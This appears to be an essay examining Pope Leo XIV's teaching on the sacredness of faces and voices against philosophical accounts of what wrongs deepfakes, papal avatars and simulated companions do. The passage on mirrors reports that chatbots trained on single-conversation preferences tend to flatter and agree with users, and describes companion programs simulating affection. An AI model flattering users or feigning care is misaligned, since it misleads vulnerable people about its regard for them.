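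Catholic teaching on dignity gives the clearest solution. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV distinguishes four senses of the word. Moral dignity depends on how people choose and act, social dignity on their living conditions and the respect they receive, and existential dignity on how they see their own worth. These three can grow or shrink. Ontological dignity belongs to human beings simply because they exist and God has "willed, created and loved" them, and no sin, failure or humiliation can reduce it. Leo's reflection resembles ontological dignity, whereas Gregory's stamp resembles moral dignity because it changes when a person stops loving.

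This removes the contradiction but changes whose love is involved. Gregory meant people's love for one another, as the saying of Jesus shows. A mark that survives every failure of human love can only be God's love for people. Leo has good Catholic authority for believing in such a mark, but this passage of Gregory doesn't support it.

Leo also writes that preserving faces and voices means preserving this indelible reflection, which is puzzling because something indelible doesn't need preserving. He presumably means that although the reflection God put there remains, other people can lose the habit of seeing someone's face as the face of a person whom God loves. On this reading, simulated faces endanger those who look at them. A deepfake of a woman cannot lower her dignity, but it can lead her neighbours to treat her face as raw material.

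### Gregory on the voice

Leo does not cite Gregory on the voice, although the treatise discusses voices much more than faces. In chapter 8 Gregory argues that people can speak because they have hands. Without hands they would have to gather food with their mouths, so their faces would be long and pointed, their lips thick and stiff, and they would bleat, bark or neigh. Because hands gather the food, the mouth is "at leisure for the service of the reason". He adds that people also use their hands to converse, by writing.

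In chapter 9 Gregory explains why reason needs a voice. The mind has no body, so its thoughts would remain "incommunicable and isolated" unless something made them perceptible. The mind therefore plays the vocal organs as a musician plays an instrument. Gregory describes this instrument as a cross between a flute and a lyre. Breath from the windpipe works like the breath in a flute, and the palate and nostrils make the sound louder. The tongue, cheeks and throat vary it, as a player does on strings. In chapter 10 he turns to how the mind takes things in, and compares it to a large city that people enter by different gates, such as the ears and the eyes.

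This supports Leo's claim that people meet through their voices. If each mind is hidden, people have to rely on what others say and show, and a machine that produces convincing speech imitates the evidence they use to know that another mind is there. But Gregory treats the voice as a tool of the mind. He does not call it sacred, and in these chapters he is not interested in how one person's voice differs from another's.

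Gregory would also have doubted that a face or a voice can fully reveal someone. In chapter 11, he argues that we don't understand even our own minds ("Who has understood his own mind?"). He takes this as part of our likeness to God, since nobody can comprehend God, and a perfectly comprehensible creature would be a poor image of him. Leo opens the message by saying that faces and voices reveal a person's unrepeatable identity, which on Gregory's view can be only partly true. But Leo comes close to Gregory in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he warns against the pretence that a digital language can translate everything, even "the mystery of the person", into data.

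Leo and Gregory differ more over uniqueness. Leo values faces and voices because no two people share them. In chapter 16, Gregory argues that the words "God created man" refer to all of humanity, from the first person to the last, whom God foresaw together "as it were in one body". He writes that the image of God is "not in part of our nature" but extends equally to the whole race, so he locates it in what people have in common. His view supports equal dignity well, but it does not help show that a particular face is sacred because it is unique. For that, Leo has to rely on his claim that each person has an irreplaceable and inimitable vocation.

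Two other passages would have supported Leo's argument better than the one he chose. In chapter 16, Gregory puts freedom first among the good things that make up the image of God, because human beings are "not in bondage to any natural power". Leo makes much the same point when he denies that we are a species made of predefined biochemical algorithms.

In chapter 15 Gregory imagines a stone carved to look like a loaf of bread, with the right size, shape and colour. People may call it bread, but wrongly, because nobody can eat it. He uses the example to explain why animals have a "soul" in name only, since in his view a soul in the full sense must be able to reason. The same test applies to a program that someone calls a friend. We have to ask whether it can do what a friend does, however closely it resembles one.

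### People without a voice or a recognisable face

In his first sentence, Leo calls faces and voices distinctive features "of every person". But some people are born unable to speak, and others lose their speech through a stroke or throat cancer. Burns and disease can change a face so much that old friends don't recognize it. If God's mark is on the face and people are God's partners in conversation because they can speak, these people seem to have less of what makes a person sacred.

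In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that a person's dignity does not depend on their abilities, wealth or position, or even on whether their choices are right or wrong. He calls it "particularly insidious" to suggest that people must earn or justify their worth. He then quotes *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, which states that every person has "an infinite dignity, inalienably grounded in his or her very being", whatever their circumstances or state. Leo calls this dignity infinite because God's love has no limit and because nothing a person does or suffers can cancel it.

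A face is therefore a sign of dignity, not its source. A woman who has lost her voice has lost one way of showing who she is, but she is as much God's image as before. The Bible also supports this view. When God calls Moses, the greatest of the prophets, Moses protests that he is slow of speech, and God lets Moses's brother Aaron speak for him. Isaiah describes a servant of God whose appearance is marred almost beyond human likeness and who does not open his mouth. Christians have always seen Jesus in that figure. Leo writes that God made himself known in the voice and face of Jesus. On the cross, that face was disfigured and that voice finally fell silent.

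Gregory also has an answer in chapter 9, where he imagines a skilled musician who has lost his voice and makes his art known with a flute, a lyre or the voices of others. The musician can do this because his art does not depend on his own throat. In chapter 12, Gregory compares a damaged body to a flute ruined by time or a fall. The flute stays mute even when an excellent player blows into it, but the player keeps his skill. By the same reasoning, people who sign, write or type, and patients who speak with a synthetic voice, are using their voices in the sense that matters to Leo.

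This answer is convincing, but it makes Leo's claim more modest. If people keep their full dignity without a face or a voice, then faces and voices are sacred only because they belong to someone. They have no holiness of their own for a copy to violate, so anyone who objects to a copy has to say what it does to the person. The modest claim is also easier to defend, because it avoids the odd conclusion that a recording of a woman's voice is sacred while the woman herself, no longer able to speak, has nothing sacred left but her face.

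### What Leo added in May

Leo's address to conference participants on 22 May was more openly religious than the message. He said that the Church's first concern is the eternal salvation of every person, and that this must guide its use of media and AI. He repeated that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological" and spoke of "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human". He also concluded, as he had not in January, that truly preserving anyone's face and voice "must necessarily entail an encounter" with Christ.

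He reasons that we cannot preserve what we do not understand, and that human beings understand themselves only through Christ. He cites the Letter to the Colossians, which calls Christ "the image of the invisible God." Genesis says that God made people in his image, and in Colossians that image is Christ, a person with a face. This is a firmer basis for the sacredness of faces than the footnote on Gregory, because it does not depend on how one translates *prosopon*.

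It also makes the argument harder for non-Christians to accept. In the January message, Leo asks lawmakers and software developers to protect people, whether or not those he asks are Christian. If preserving a voice necessarily involves meeting Christ, a law against voice cloning cannot really preserve one. The word "true" allows that a law might still preserve a voice in part, and he was speaking to people the Vatican had invited to discuss digital education. He also concluded that lessons in digital literacy must include "the truth about God and about humanity", which a Catholic school could teach but a French state school could not.

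Leo did not use the word "sacred" in the address, and he does not apply it to faces and voices in the paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* on the image of God and human dignity. The only face he mentions there is that of Jesus, which he says is the most concrete expression of the mystery of God's love. He says each person has dignity because God willed and loved them. This dignity belongs to the whole human being, and people who cannot speak have it too. The encyclical carries more authority than the message, and its account of dignity does not depend on the claim that faces and voices are sacred.

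### What an unbeliever could accept

A reader who rejects all of this theology can still see why Leo singles out faces and voices rather than other parts of the body. Gregory's account of the voice still holds even for those who think the mind is simply the brain at work. Either way, other people's thoughts are hidden from us, and we depend on their faces and words to learn what they think.

Many unbelievers also hold that every human being has worth regardless of ability or success. Leo expects this, and in the encyclical he praises the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not mention God. He also recalls Francis's view that reason can discover universal values by examining human nature. Someone who accepts equal worth on such grounds can call a face inviolable, meaning that nobody may use it as mere material. Leo's argument mostly uses "sacred" in this sense.

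Leo's position and an unbeliever's differ when no living person is wronged. Suppose a company makes a degrading video of a man who died two hundred years ago, has no living descendants and appears in no history book. The company says openly that the video is artificial. An unbeliever may find it distasteful but will have trouble saying who has suffered. Leo can answer that God loved this man and still does, and that the company had no right to use his face this way.

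## What wrong is done when a real person's face or voice is fabricated?

Someone can make a deepfake from photographs or recordings without any contact with the person it shows, so it takes some argument to show that the maker has wronged that person. The maker may have taken over something sacred, as Leo's message suggests. He may also have deprived the person of control over how they appear to others, or injured them, for instance by ruining their reputation. A cruel deepfake usually does all three, so milder and stranger cases are more useful for telling these explanations apart.

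### Deepfakes in two Vatican texts

Leo writes that AI can deceive us by appropriating our faces and voices. He does not explain why appropriating them is wrong, but it follows from what he says about their sacredness. On that view, making a deepfake of a real person is wrong even if it fools nobody and the person never finds out.

In his one sentence on deepfakes, Leo XIV calls them harmful and writes that they violate people's privacy and intimacy "without their consent". He does not mention sacredness there. He also leaves open whether a person could consent to such use of their face. People can usually let others use what is theirs, but if a face is sacred, its owner may not be free to give that permission.

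A year earlier, on 28 January 2025, two Vatican offices published a longer note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, with Francis's approval. It defines a deepfake as "a false depiction of a person, edited or generated by an AI algorithm". It treats deepfakes as a deliberate misuse of AI and says the danger is clearest when people use them to target others. The note adds that even if the images are artificial, the victims suffer real damage, including "real wounds in their human dignity". Given the distinctions Leo later drew in *Magnifica Humanitas*, these must be wounds to the respect people receive or to their sense of their own worth, both of which an unbeliever would recognise as injuries.

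The Vatican note also warns that fakes weaken the trust that societies depend on. It asks people not to share images that degrade human beings, promote hatred, exploit the weak or debase "the goodness and intimacy of human sexuality". Its paragraphs on deepfakes do not mention consent or call a face sacred.

Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who signed the note as head of the Vatican's culture and education office, came closer to Leo's argument at the Rome conference on 21 May 2026. When a deepfake attaches a person's face to words they never spoke, he said, "it is the very grammar of the human encounter that is altered", according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Warns That AI ‘Deepfakes’ Threaten the Human Experience* (2026). Because everyone who speaks a language shares its grammar, his remark better explains why the rest of us should worry about deepfakes than what their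 makers do to the person shown.

### Control over how one appears

The philosopher de Ruiter (2021) argued in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. She contrasts deepfake software with a chainsaw, which has an innocent main purpose even though people can do great harm with it. The main purpose of deepfake software is to produce footage that is not genuine, though people can put it to good use. Feature films also show events that never happened, but they record actors playing a part, whereas a deepfake uses data from a real person who gave no performance.

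For any deepfake, she asks whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Deception and malice can also make a forged letter wrong, but she thinks a wrongful deepfake is distinctive because it uses someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would not want.

De Ruiter gives two reasons why this matters so much. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, because they have a will. But Kant identified the self mainly with the mind, so his principle does not explain why using someone's face is worse than using their umbrella. De Ruiter therefore adds an idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a twentieth-century French philosopher, who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, and their responses help to make us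 who we are. She quotes a surgeon discussing face transplants: "The human face is you." Her view is very close to the first step of Leo's argument, but she does not appeal to God to reach it.

De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation". Others may not make hyper-realistic footage that presents them in ways to which they would object, though the right does not let them control everything that others show of them. The word "would" makes the right flexible, because a maker need not always ask. She mentions a man who put his wife into a late-night talk show, where neither was fooled and both were presumably amused. But the word also makes the right vague, since a maker who wants to go ahead can easily persuade himself that nobody would mind.

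### Injury to the person shown

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, ask instead what happens to someone after a deepfake of them appears. Some of the harm is obvious, such as blackmail or a lost job, but they also describe three less obvious kinds. One of these, the domination of women in sexual deepfakes, is discussed separately below.

Rini and Cohen call another of these harms illocutionary harm, after the philosophers' term for what people do by speaking, such as promising or denying. According to a legend they think is almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. The aide protested that nobody would believe it. Johnson knew that, but he wanted to make the man deny it. Suppose somebody fabricates a video of the act. Even if every viewer believes the politician's denial, he has still had to make it publicly.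 Rini and Cohen hold that the video's maker has abused him as a speaker by forcing him to say something he should never have had to say.

This can happen even when the fabricated words are true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi had not come out, and for several years she avoided the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen argue that if someone had released a fabricated video of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm the claim or lie.

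Their most speculative harm is "panoptic gaslighting", in which an abuser keeps altering videos of the victim's past until she no longer trusts her memory. As some evidence that this could work, they cite an experiment in which people watched doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Participants were willing to sign false confessions, and many made up plausible reasons why they had cheated.

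Forgers and gossips could do most of this before AI, as Rini and Cohen admit. In 2016 someone cut a single word from a video of a speech by the governor of Jakarta, known as Ahok, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran rather than the way his opponents used it. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. Rini and Cohen answer that deepfakes put such powers within reach of jilted lovers and bored teenagers. Leo's argument concerns fabricated faces and voices. Ahok's were real throughout, yet he suffered more than most victims of deepfakes. If the injury is what makes a deepfake wrong, the cut video is wrong for the same reason.

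Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that such accounts leave a gap, because a deepfake can be wrong even when it causes no harm. He says people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others use their image. He cites de Ruiter among those who concentrate on harm, but that is hard to reconcile with her claim that a sexual deepfake would wrong the woman it shows even if nobody else ever saw it. Rini and Cohen are also closer to de Ruiter than the labels suggest, since being forced to speak is a loss of freedom. All of them start from what matters to the person shown. Leo's claim about sacredness is different in kind, because a face would remain sacred even if its owner did not care what anyone did with it.

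### The avatar that Leo refused

In 2025 someone asked Leo for permission to create what he called "an artificial me", an AI pope that would let anybody sign on to a website, have a personal audience and ask it questions. Leo refused. He told the journalist Elise Ann Allen on 30 July 2025 that if anybody should not have an avatar, "I would say the pope is high on the list". His account appeared in her biography of him on 18 September, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025).

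Visitors to the website might have known that the pope on the screen was artificial, so deception cannot be the whole objection. For de Ruiter, building the avatar would have wronged Leo because he had refused permission. The person who proposed it was right to ask. But this establishes only that Leo was entitled to refuse, which would be true even if he had refused on a whim.

His own reasons concern the visitors more than himself. He said that human life makes sense because of encounters with other people, and that people discover the presence of God in those relationships. heise online's *Leo XIV does not want to become an AI pope* quotes him as adding that it will be "very difficult to discover the presence of God in AI". A website can pass on what a pope has written about marriage, but an audience is a meeting with the pope, and nothing else can take his place in it.

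The avatar might also have harmed him. It would have answered thousands of questions about divorce, war and other people's sins, and got some of them wrong. Leo would have had to correct statements he had never made, the forced denial Rini and Cohen describe. His permission would have made the statements harder to disown.

Sacredness only partly explains what is wrong with an avatar of a pope. If every face is equally sacred, an avatar of a baker should be just as bad, yet Leo implied that other people come lower when he put the pope "high on the list". A pope's office sets him apart. An article from Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, argues that anyone who generates papal speech fabricates "a false Magisterium", a counterfeit of the Church's teaching authority. A pope can read a text that others helped to draft before he signs it, but nobody could have read the avatar's answers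 before it gave them.

### Fakes of popes

Others have faked Leo's likeness without asking permission. According to Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025), by September 2025 the Vatican's communication department had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube, for posting fake videos of him, and was receiving dozens of reports about fake accounts every day. One video, in which Leo seemed to praise the military ruler of Burkina Faso, reached at least a million views before YouTube closed the account that had posted it. In June 2025, fake pictures showed Leo falling down a flight of stairs outside St Peter's, and a worried acquaintance asked him if he was all right.

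In its own investigation, the news agency AFP gave YouTube a list of 26 channels that posted mainly AI-generated papal content, and YouTube closed 17 of them. TikTok removed 11 accounts with more than 1.3 million followers between them, as eNCA's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood YouTube, TikTok* reports. One TikTok video fooled viewers despite its AI label. It had 32.9 million views, according to The Peninsula's *Pope spreads digital word to tackle AI-generated fakes* (2026).

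The number of fakes changes how Rini and Cohen's idea of forced denial applies to Leo. They imagine a politician who holds one press conference to deny one video. The Vatican has said that it cannot publicly refute every fake, so Leo's silence about a video is no longer evidence of whether it is genuine. The department advises that a quotation missing from the Vatican's own websites is probably fake, so Leo has in effect had to issue a permanent denial of everything that does not appear there. In February 2026 he wrote to the bishops and invited them to carry a feed of official Vatican news on parish and diocesan websites.

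Some of the worst harm is to the audience. *Fake videos of Pope Leo target elderly Catholics* (Edwards, 2026) describes invented stories on YouTube, including one that Leo had cancelled the sacrament of confession. An elderly viewer who believes it may stop going to confession, which is a serious loss by Catholic standards. But the viewer is not the person shown, so this loss is not part of the wrong the video's maker did to Leo.

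#### The collapse and the hospital room

Leo really was ill in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October surgeons removed the lower lobe of his right lung in a planned operation, and an examination confirmed lung cancer. *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that the Vatican press office said the operation had succeeded without complications.

False reports of an illness had begun before that. Gomes's *Papa Leão XIV sentiu-se mal subitamente na Praça de São Pedro?* (2026) refuted a story on 18 September that Leo had suddenly been taken ill in St Peter's Square. By 14 October, Facebook users were sharing pictures of clergy holding him up as he slumped in the square. Wannenmacher found that these were AI-made. One post carried an "AI content" label, and the decorations on Leo's red vestments differed between the two pictures, though both supposedly showed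 the same emergency. Two days later, Crónica Central's *Son falsas las primeras imágenes del papa León XIV difundidas como reales* (2026) reported that the supposed first pictures of him after the operation were also AI-made. At that point, the only real photographs of his stay were taken around the time of his arrival at the Gemelli hospital in Rome, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale* (2026).

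The Italian magazine observed that the hospital pictures gave the impression that someone had breached the Pope's privacy. Nobody had, and the fabricated pictures revealed nothing about him. Leo's phrase about violating "privacy and intimacy" still applies, because people who are ill want to decide who sees them in bed. The maker of a false hospital picture takes that decision away by showing millions of strangers a sick man in his room, even though the details are invented. De Ruiter's right to self-representation covers this wrong.

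Rini and Cohen would ask whether Leo was harmed. The Vatican had already announced the diagnosis by October, so the pictures did not force him to disclose it. The September story could have been worse for him. If Leo already knew that he needed an operation, he faced the same problem as de Rossi, because he could not have answered the story fully without discussing his health before he was ready.

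The makers of these pictures used a pope's suffering to attract attention, before and after he really was suffering, which is a clear example of treating a person as material. If they misused something sacred, it was in this way and not by showing him in pain. Looking weak is not degrading, least of all for Christians, who hang images of the dying Christ in their churches.

#### The advice on love

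In November 2026, after Leo visited Peru, a fake recording of his voice giving advice about love spread through Facebook. In a fact-check on 20 November, *Es falso el audio que atribuye al papa León XIV consejos*, Colos (2026) noted the recording's flat tone and unnatural breathing. A detection program put the probability that it was artificial at 99%. The most popular post had more than 1.4 million views and 13,000 shares.

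It is hard to say whom this hurt. Some listeners may have found the advice helpful, and a few may have settled a quarrel by following it. If the wrong lies in injury, the only effects to cite are small or indirect, such as another fake for the Vatican to deal with. De Ruiter can say that Leo would object, which is a safe guess after what he told Allen. She also borrows a useful idea from the researchers Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson, who call deepfakes "persona plagiarism". The maker of a deepfake reverses ordinary plagiarism by crediting his own words to someone else. He does so because strangers would ignore his advice if he gave it in his own voice.

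In Leo's account, a voice should "say" the person it belongs to, but the recording used the sound of his voice to express somebody else. This would be true even if all the advice were correct Catholic teaching, as it may be in some of the YouTube videos, which include plausible reflections on the Eucharist.

### Sexual deepfakes

Popes are unusual victims of deepfakes. In October 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Most used the faces of celebrities, but some people had made videos of their friends and classmates. De Ruiter quotes women who discovered such videos of themselves. Kate wanted to shout "That's not me!", and Tina said that it felt "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be".

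Rini and Cohen call the harm "virtual domination". Men on Reddit would casually order a deepfake of a particular actress in a particular sex act. The video joins one woman's face to another woman's body without either woman's consent, and the maker controls everything the resulting figure does. The customers could have watched many videos of performers who had consented to appear, but they wanted a specific woman, which suggests that part of the appeal was power over her.

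All three accounts condemn these videos, and they differ only when the maker keeps one to himself. Suppose he watches it alone and deletes it, and the woman never learns of it. She feels no distress and her reputation is intact. Rini and Cohen could still say that he has dominated her, but they would have to count as harm something that makes no difference to her life. Benn points out in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* that there was a public outcry over the creation of these videos but much less effort to explain what is objectionable about creating them. For De Ruiter, it is wrong because the woman would certainly object. For Leo, it is wrong because the man has used a person as a thing, whether or not she knows. Both explanations seem merely to describe what most people already feel about the case, but an account on which nothing was wrong would be missing something.

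De Ruiter and the Church disagree again if the woman consents. An actress might license her face, for a good fee, to a studio that makes sexual deepfakes and labels them as fake. De Ruiter would have little to object to, provided that nobody acted with malice. The Church would still object, because the Vatican note tells people not to share images that debase sexuality. But the Church says the same of ordinary filmed pornography, so this disagreement is about sex and has little to do with copied faces.

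### A patient's own voice

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses the muscles used in speech. A patient who records herself in time can have a program clone her voice, and later type sentences for the clone to say. De Ruiter counts this among the best uses of the technology. Her family know that the sound is artificial, even if they find it uncanny, and the patient regains some power over how she presents herself.

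The patient has chosen to use the voice clone, and nobody is injured. Leo's message lists the simulation of voices among the ways AI intrudes on human relationships, and it makes no exception for her. But she uses the clone to speak to her husband, so the simulation serves their relationship, and reading the message as forbidding it would defeat Leo's purpose.

The clone becomes more doubtful when the device suggests what to say. Typing is slow for someone with weak hands, and a language model can offer her complete sentences. If she picks one because she is tired, her husband hears her voice say something she did not quite mean. Agreeing to the clone does not mean agreeing to every sentence it speaks. Leo's idea that a voice should express the person is a better test here than a signed consent form, because it applies to each thing the voice says. It also distinguishes the patient's clone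 from the AI avatar of himself that Leo refused. The technology is much the same, but she decides what to say, whereas the avatar would have answered for Leo without his involvement.

### Satire

On 16 October 2026, three days after Leo's operation, fact-checkers examined a report that the American vice-president JD Vance was going to visit him. According to Lead Stories' *NO Evidence JD Vance Is Scheduled To Visit Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the report began as a joke on a self-described satire account, and people took it for news. Although the joke was not a deepfake, it shows how easily satire can spread without the label that identifies it as satire.

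Satirists who do use deepfakes have met the same problem. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Trump's mouth visibly didn't match the rest of his face, and at the end he said that climate change was fake, "just like this video". Some commenters on the party's page still believed it. The comedian Jordan Peele was more careful that year. He made a fake Barack Obama insult Trump, then split the screen to show himself speaking the words.

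Satire is awkward for de Ruiter because its targets nearly always object. If their objection were decisive, any politician could block satire of himself. She avoids this by limiting the right to hyper-realistic footage, so it doesn't cover cartoons or impressions. But a politician could still forbid an openly labelled deepfake that fooled nobody and made a fair point. Rini and Cohen can handle this case more easily, since they can ask how much the deepfake hurts him and whether it forces him to respond.

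The picture of Francis in a long white puffer coat, which spread widely in 2023, is a mild case of the same kind. It deceived many people and may have made a pope with simple tastes look vain, but it is hard to believe that it did him serious harm. Francis might have objected or laughed. If copying a sacred face were always a grave matter, this picture would be one too, which seems absurd. The Vatican note's test, whether an image degrades someone, is more sensible. The Church has also long put up with mockery. Since the sixteenth century, Romans have posted rude verses about popes on a statue called Pasquino, as if the statue were speaking.

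### The dead

In 2018 the company CereProc produced a recording of John F. Kennedy delivering the speech he was due to give in Dallas the day he was murdered. An AI version of Salvador Dalí greets visitors at the Dalí museum in Florida and offers to take a selfie with them. Neither man could give permission. De Ruiter proposes asking the next of kin, who probably know best what the dead person would have wanted, though she admits that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly over money. Dalí had no surviving relatives and left his estate to Spain, so a Spanish foundation gave permission for him.

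But heirs have interests of their own, so what the dead person wanted seems a better guide. By that standard, the Kennedy recording is easier to defend than the museum's Dalí, although it is more likely to be mistaken for a real recording. Kennedy had the speech ready and meant to give it. We can only guess whether Dalí would have wanted to pose with tourists, though his love of publicity makes it plausible.

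Most of the special harms Rini and Cohen describe, such as being forced to deny a video or made to doubt one's own memory, require a living victim. They could count a widow's distress, or perhaps damage to the dead person's reputation, but the injury weakens as those who remember him die. The actor Robin Williams took precautions in his will, which bans commercial use of his voice and image until 2039, 25 years after his death.

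A legal ban can expire after 25 years, but Leo cannot put a time limit on the sacredness of a face, because Christians believe that the dead are still alive to God and will rise again with their bodies. His account is therefore the most protective of the three for forgotten people. But it does not imply that every re-creation wrongs them. A museum that re-creates a forgotten man reading his own letters aloud may be doing him a kindness.

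### Icons

Christians have made likenesses of the dead for most of their history, but in the eighth century Byzantine emperors had icons removed or destroyed, partly because the Ten Commandments forbid carved images. The bishops at the Second Council of Nicaea approved icons in 787. They distinguished the reverence people may show to an image from the worship they owe to God alone, and repeated an old principle from Basil of Caesarea that the honour people pay to an image passes to the one it represents.

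Sacredness therefore does not make every copy wrong. The painters did not have anyone's consent, but they assumed that the saints would approve. De Ruiter allows roughly the same assumption when a maker has no reason to expect an objection.

Basil's principle also helps Leo's argument, because if honour passes through an image to a person, so does contempt. People who do not care for icons know this from ordinary life. A man who finds his photograph on someone's dartboard feels insulted, though the darts have not touched him, and he would have reason to feel insulted even if he had never found it. This answers the difficulty about the woman asleep in another country. The maker of a sexual deepfake does to her, in a sense, what he does to the picture, even before he has shown it to anyone.

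An icon painter also writes the saint's name on the icon, uses a style that nobody could mistake for a photograph, and does not offer the image as evidence that the saint did a particular thing. A deepfake usually looks like a record of an event, so its maker gives false testimony about someone as well as copying her face.

Icons are also silent. The Vatican note quotes a psalm that mocks idols because they "have mouths but do not speak", and remarks that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or seem to. It also cites a passage in the Book of Revelation in which a false prophet makes the image of a beast talk. The note warns against putting AI in the place of God and does not have avatars of popes in mind, but the comparison fits the AI pope that Leo refused. A Catholic can pray before an icon of Saint Peter without expecting it to answer, and if she hears an answer,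 she does not believe that it came from the icon. Visitors to the AI pope, however, would have come to get answers from it.

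## What is wrong with a face or voice that belongs to no one?

Virtual influencers and chatbots do not have to copy a real person's face or voice, so an objection to them cannot rest on consent or on the sacredness of a particular person's face. Leo has two other objections. People often cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person, and they may settle for a program that reflects their own thoughts instead of meeting someone different from themselves. He moves between these objections within a few sentences, but they are separate problems, because a clear label would greatly reduce the deception without stopping people from settling for the program.

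### Deception

Leo XIV begins with people scrolling through their feeds, unsure whether an account belongs to a person or a bot. He complains that undisclosed bots influence public debate and private choices. Suppose a thousand accounts praise a politician. A reader assumes that a thousand people hold this view, and she may change her mind or keep quiet. If one person runs all the accounts, he has misled her about what other people think, even if every sentence she read was true.

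The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, an atheist, had already made a fiercer version of this complaint. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He also wanted the law to hold companies liable for generating them, which the essay's subtitle calls "an immoral act of vandalism". The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the main passages in *Dennett on AI*.

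Fake people are like forged money, which cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and also makes people warier of genuine notes. Dennett thought that fake people would do enormous damage to trust even if everyone learned to expose them reliably. He worried most about democracy, which depends on citizens who know what they are agreeing to. Whoever controls convincing fake people can exploit citizens' fears to persuade them to accept policies that make them easier to manipulate. Citizens may also stop paying attention, which he thought would leave them just as powerless. His remedies included a digital watermark, modelled on the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it.

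Dennett's argument about deception does not depend on God, a theory of friendship, or the claim that chatbots have no minds. He was known for the "intentional stance", the view that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps us predict what it will do. Some readers of Daily Nous therefore doubted that he could consistently call a convincing artificial person counterfeit. Others replied that having beliefs is different from posing as a human being. That reply seems right, since a machine with real beliefs could still lie about being human.

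If what is wrong with a simulated face or voice is that its identity is hidden, disclosing that identity solves the problem. Leo asks media companies to label AI-made content clearly. People can overlook a label or crop it out, but those are reasons to make labels better.

Leo also calls chatbots "deceptive" for a reason that has little to do with hidden identity. He says their human manner deceives people, "particularly the most vulnerable". Nearly everyone who opens a chatbot knows that it is a program, but they may still wrongly believe that it cares about them. If a companion program greets a user with "I missed you", a notice that it is a program does not make the sentence true. Most adults can treat such a line as they would a line in a play, but a lonely fourteen-year-old may not. He would need to be told that the affection is simulated, as well as that he is talking to a program.

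### A world of mirrors

Leo's second argument is about people substituting AI systems for one another. In the Italian text, published in the bulletin of the Holy See Press Office, he writes of "l'altro", the other, in the singular, and concludes that there can be no relationship or friendship without welcoming "alterità", otherness. The official English is less definite: "without embracing others, there can be no relationships or friendships" sounds like advice to be friendly. A friend who is really different from us notices what we have missed, sometimes says no, and wants things we would rather not give.

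Labeling a simulated person as software does not prevent it from replacing human relationships. A man who knows he is talking to software can still spend every evening with it and stop calling his sister.

Such programs are likely to flatter their users because of how they are trained. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models on the preferences users express in single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. They suggest that this may explain why current models are so sociable and so ready to agree.

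Calling a chatbot a mirror overstates the case. A chatbot trained on many people's writing can easily produce ideas that would never have occurred to the user. Leo also writes, in the next paragraph of the message, that AI models reflect the outlook of the people who build them and can impose it on others, so a chatbot can reflect more than the user's own thoughts.

The user of a chatbot lacks a companion with a life of their own. A friend may need a lift to the hospital, or take offence and wait for an apology. A developer could make a chatbot that argues and sulks, but the user could change its settings or delete it when he got tired of it. This version of Leo's argument is stronger than the one about mirrors, because it does not depend on chatbots being bland or servile.

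#### Buber and Levinas

Martin Buber made a similar argument in *I and Thou* (1923), which distinguishes two ways of relating to what is around us. In an I–It relation, a person uses, studies or classifies something. In an I–Thou relation, he addresses another with his whole being and does not treat the other as a bundle of characteristics. Buber held that people become themselves only through I–Thou relations. When a program catalogues a user's thoughts, or a user opens an app to feel better, the relation resembles I–It.

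But Buber thought that a person could stand in an I–Thou relation even to a tree, so someone who feels a real bond with a chatbot could quote him against Leo.

Emmanuel Levinas fits the complaint about mirrors better. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argued that another person always exceeds any idea I form of them, and he used the word "face" for the way that person confronts me and makes a demand on me, above all not to kill. A world arranged to suit me contains nobody who can call me into question like that. But Levinas did not mean physical features, so an image generator that produces eyes and a mouth has not produced a face in his sense. Leo's argument, which is about visible faces and audible voices, therefore differs from his even where the vocabulary is the same.

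Leo names neither philosopher in the message or in his address of 22 May, and nothing in either text shows that he drew on them. He did not need to, since Catholic writers such as Ratzinger and von Balthasar had also made the relation to another person central to their accounts. Comparing Leo with the two philosophers still helps to explain what he means.

### The desire for other people

In January, Leo XIV conceded only that the human manner of chatbots can be entertaining. He went further in May, in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which discusses people's private use of AI. There he grants that imitated advice, empathy, friendship "and even love" can be engaging and "at times genuinely helpful".

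Pope Leo says that less discerning users may come to believe they have a relationship with a real person. But he says the main danger is that people may "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". He thinks this risk is greatest for people who already have few real relationships.

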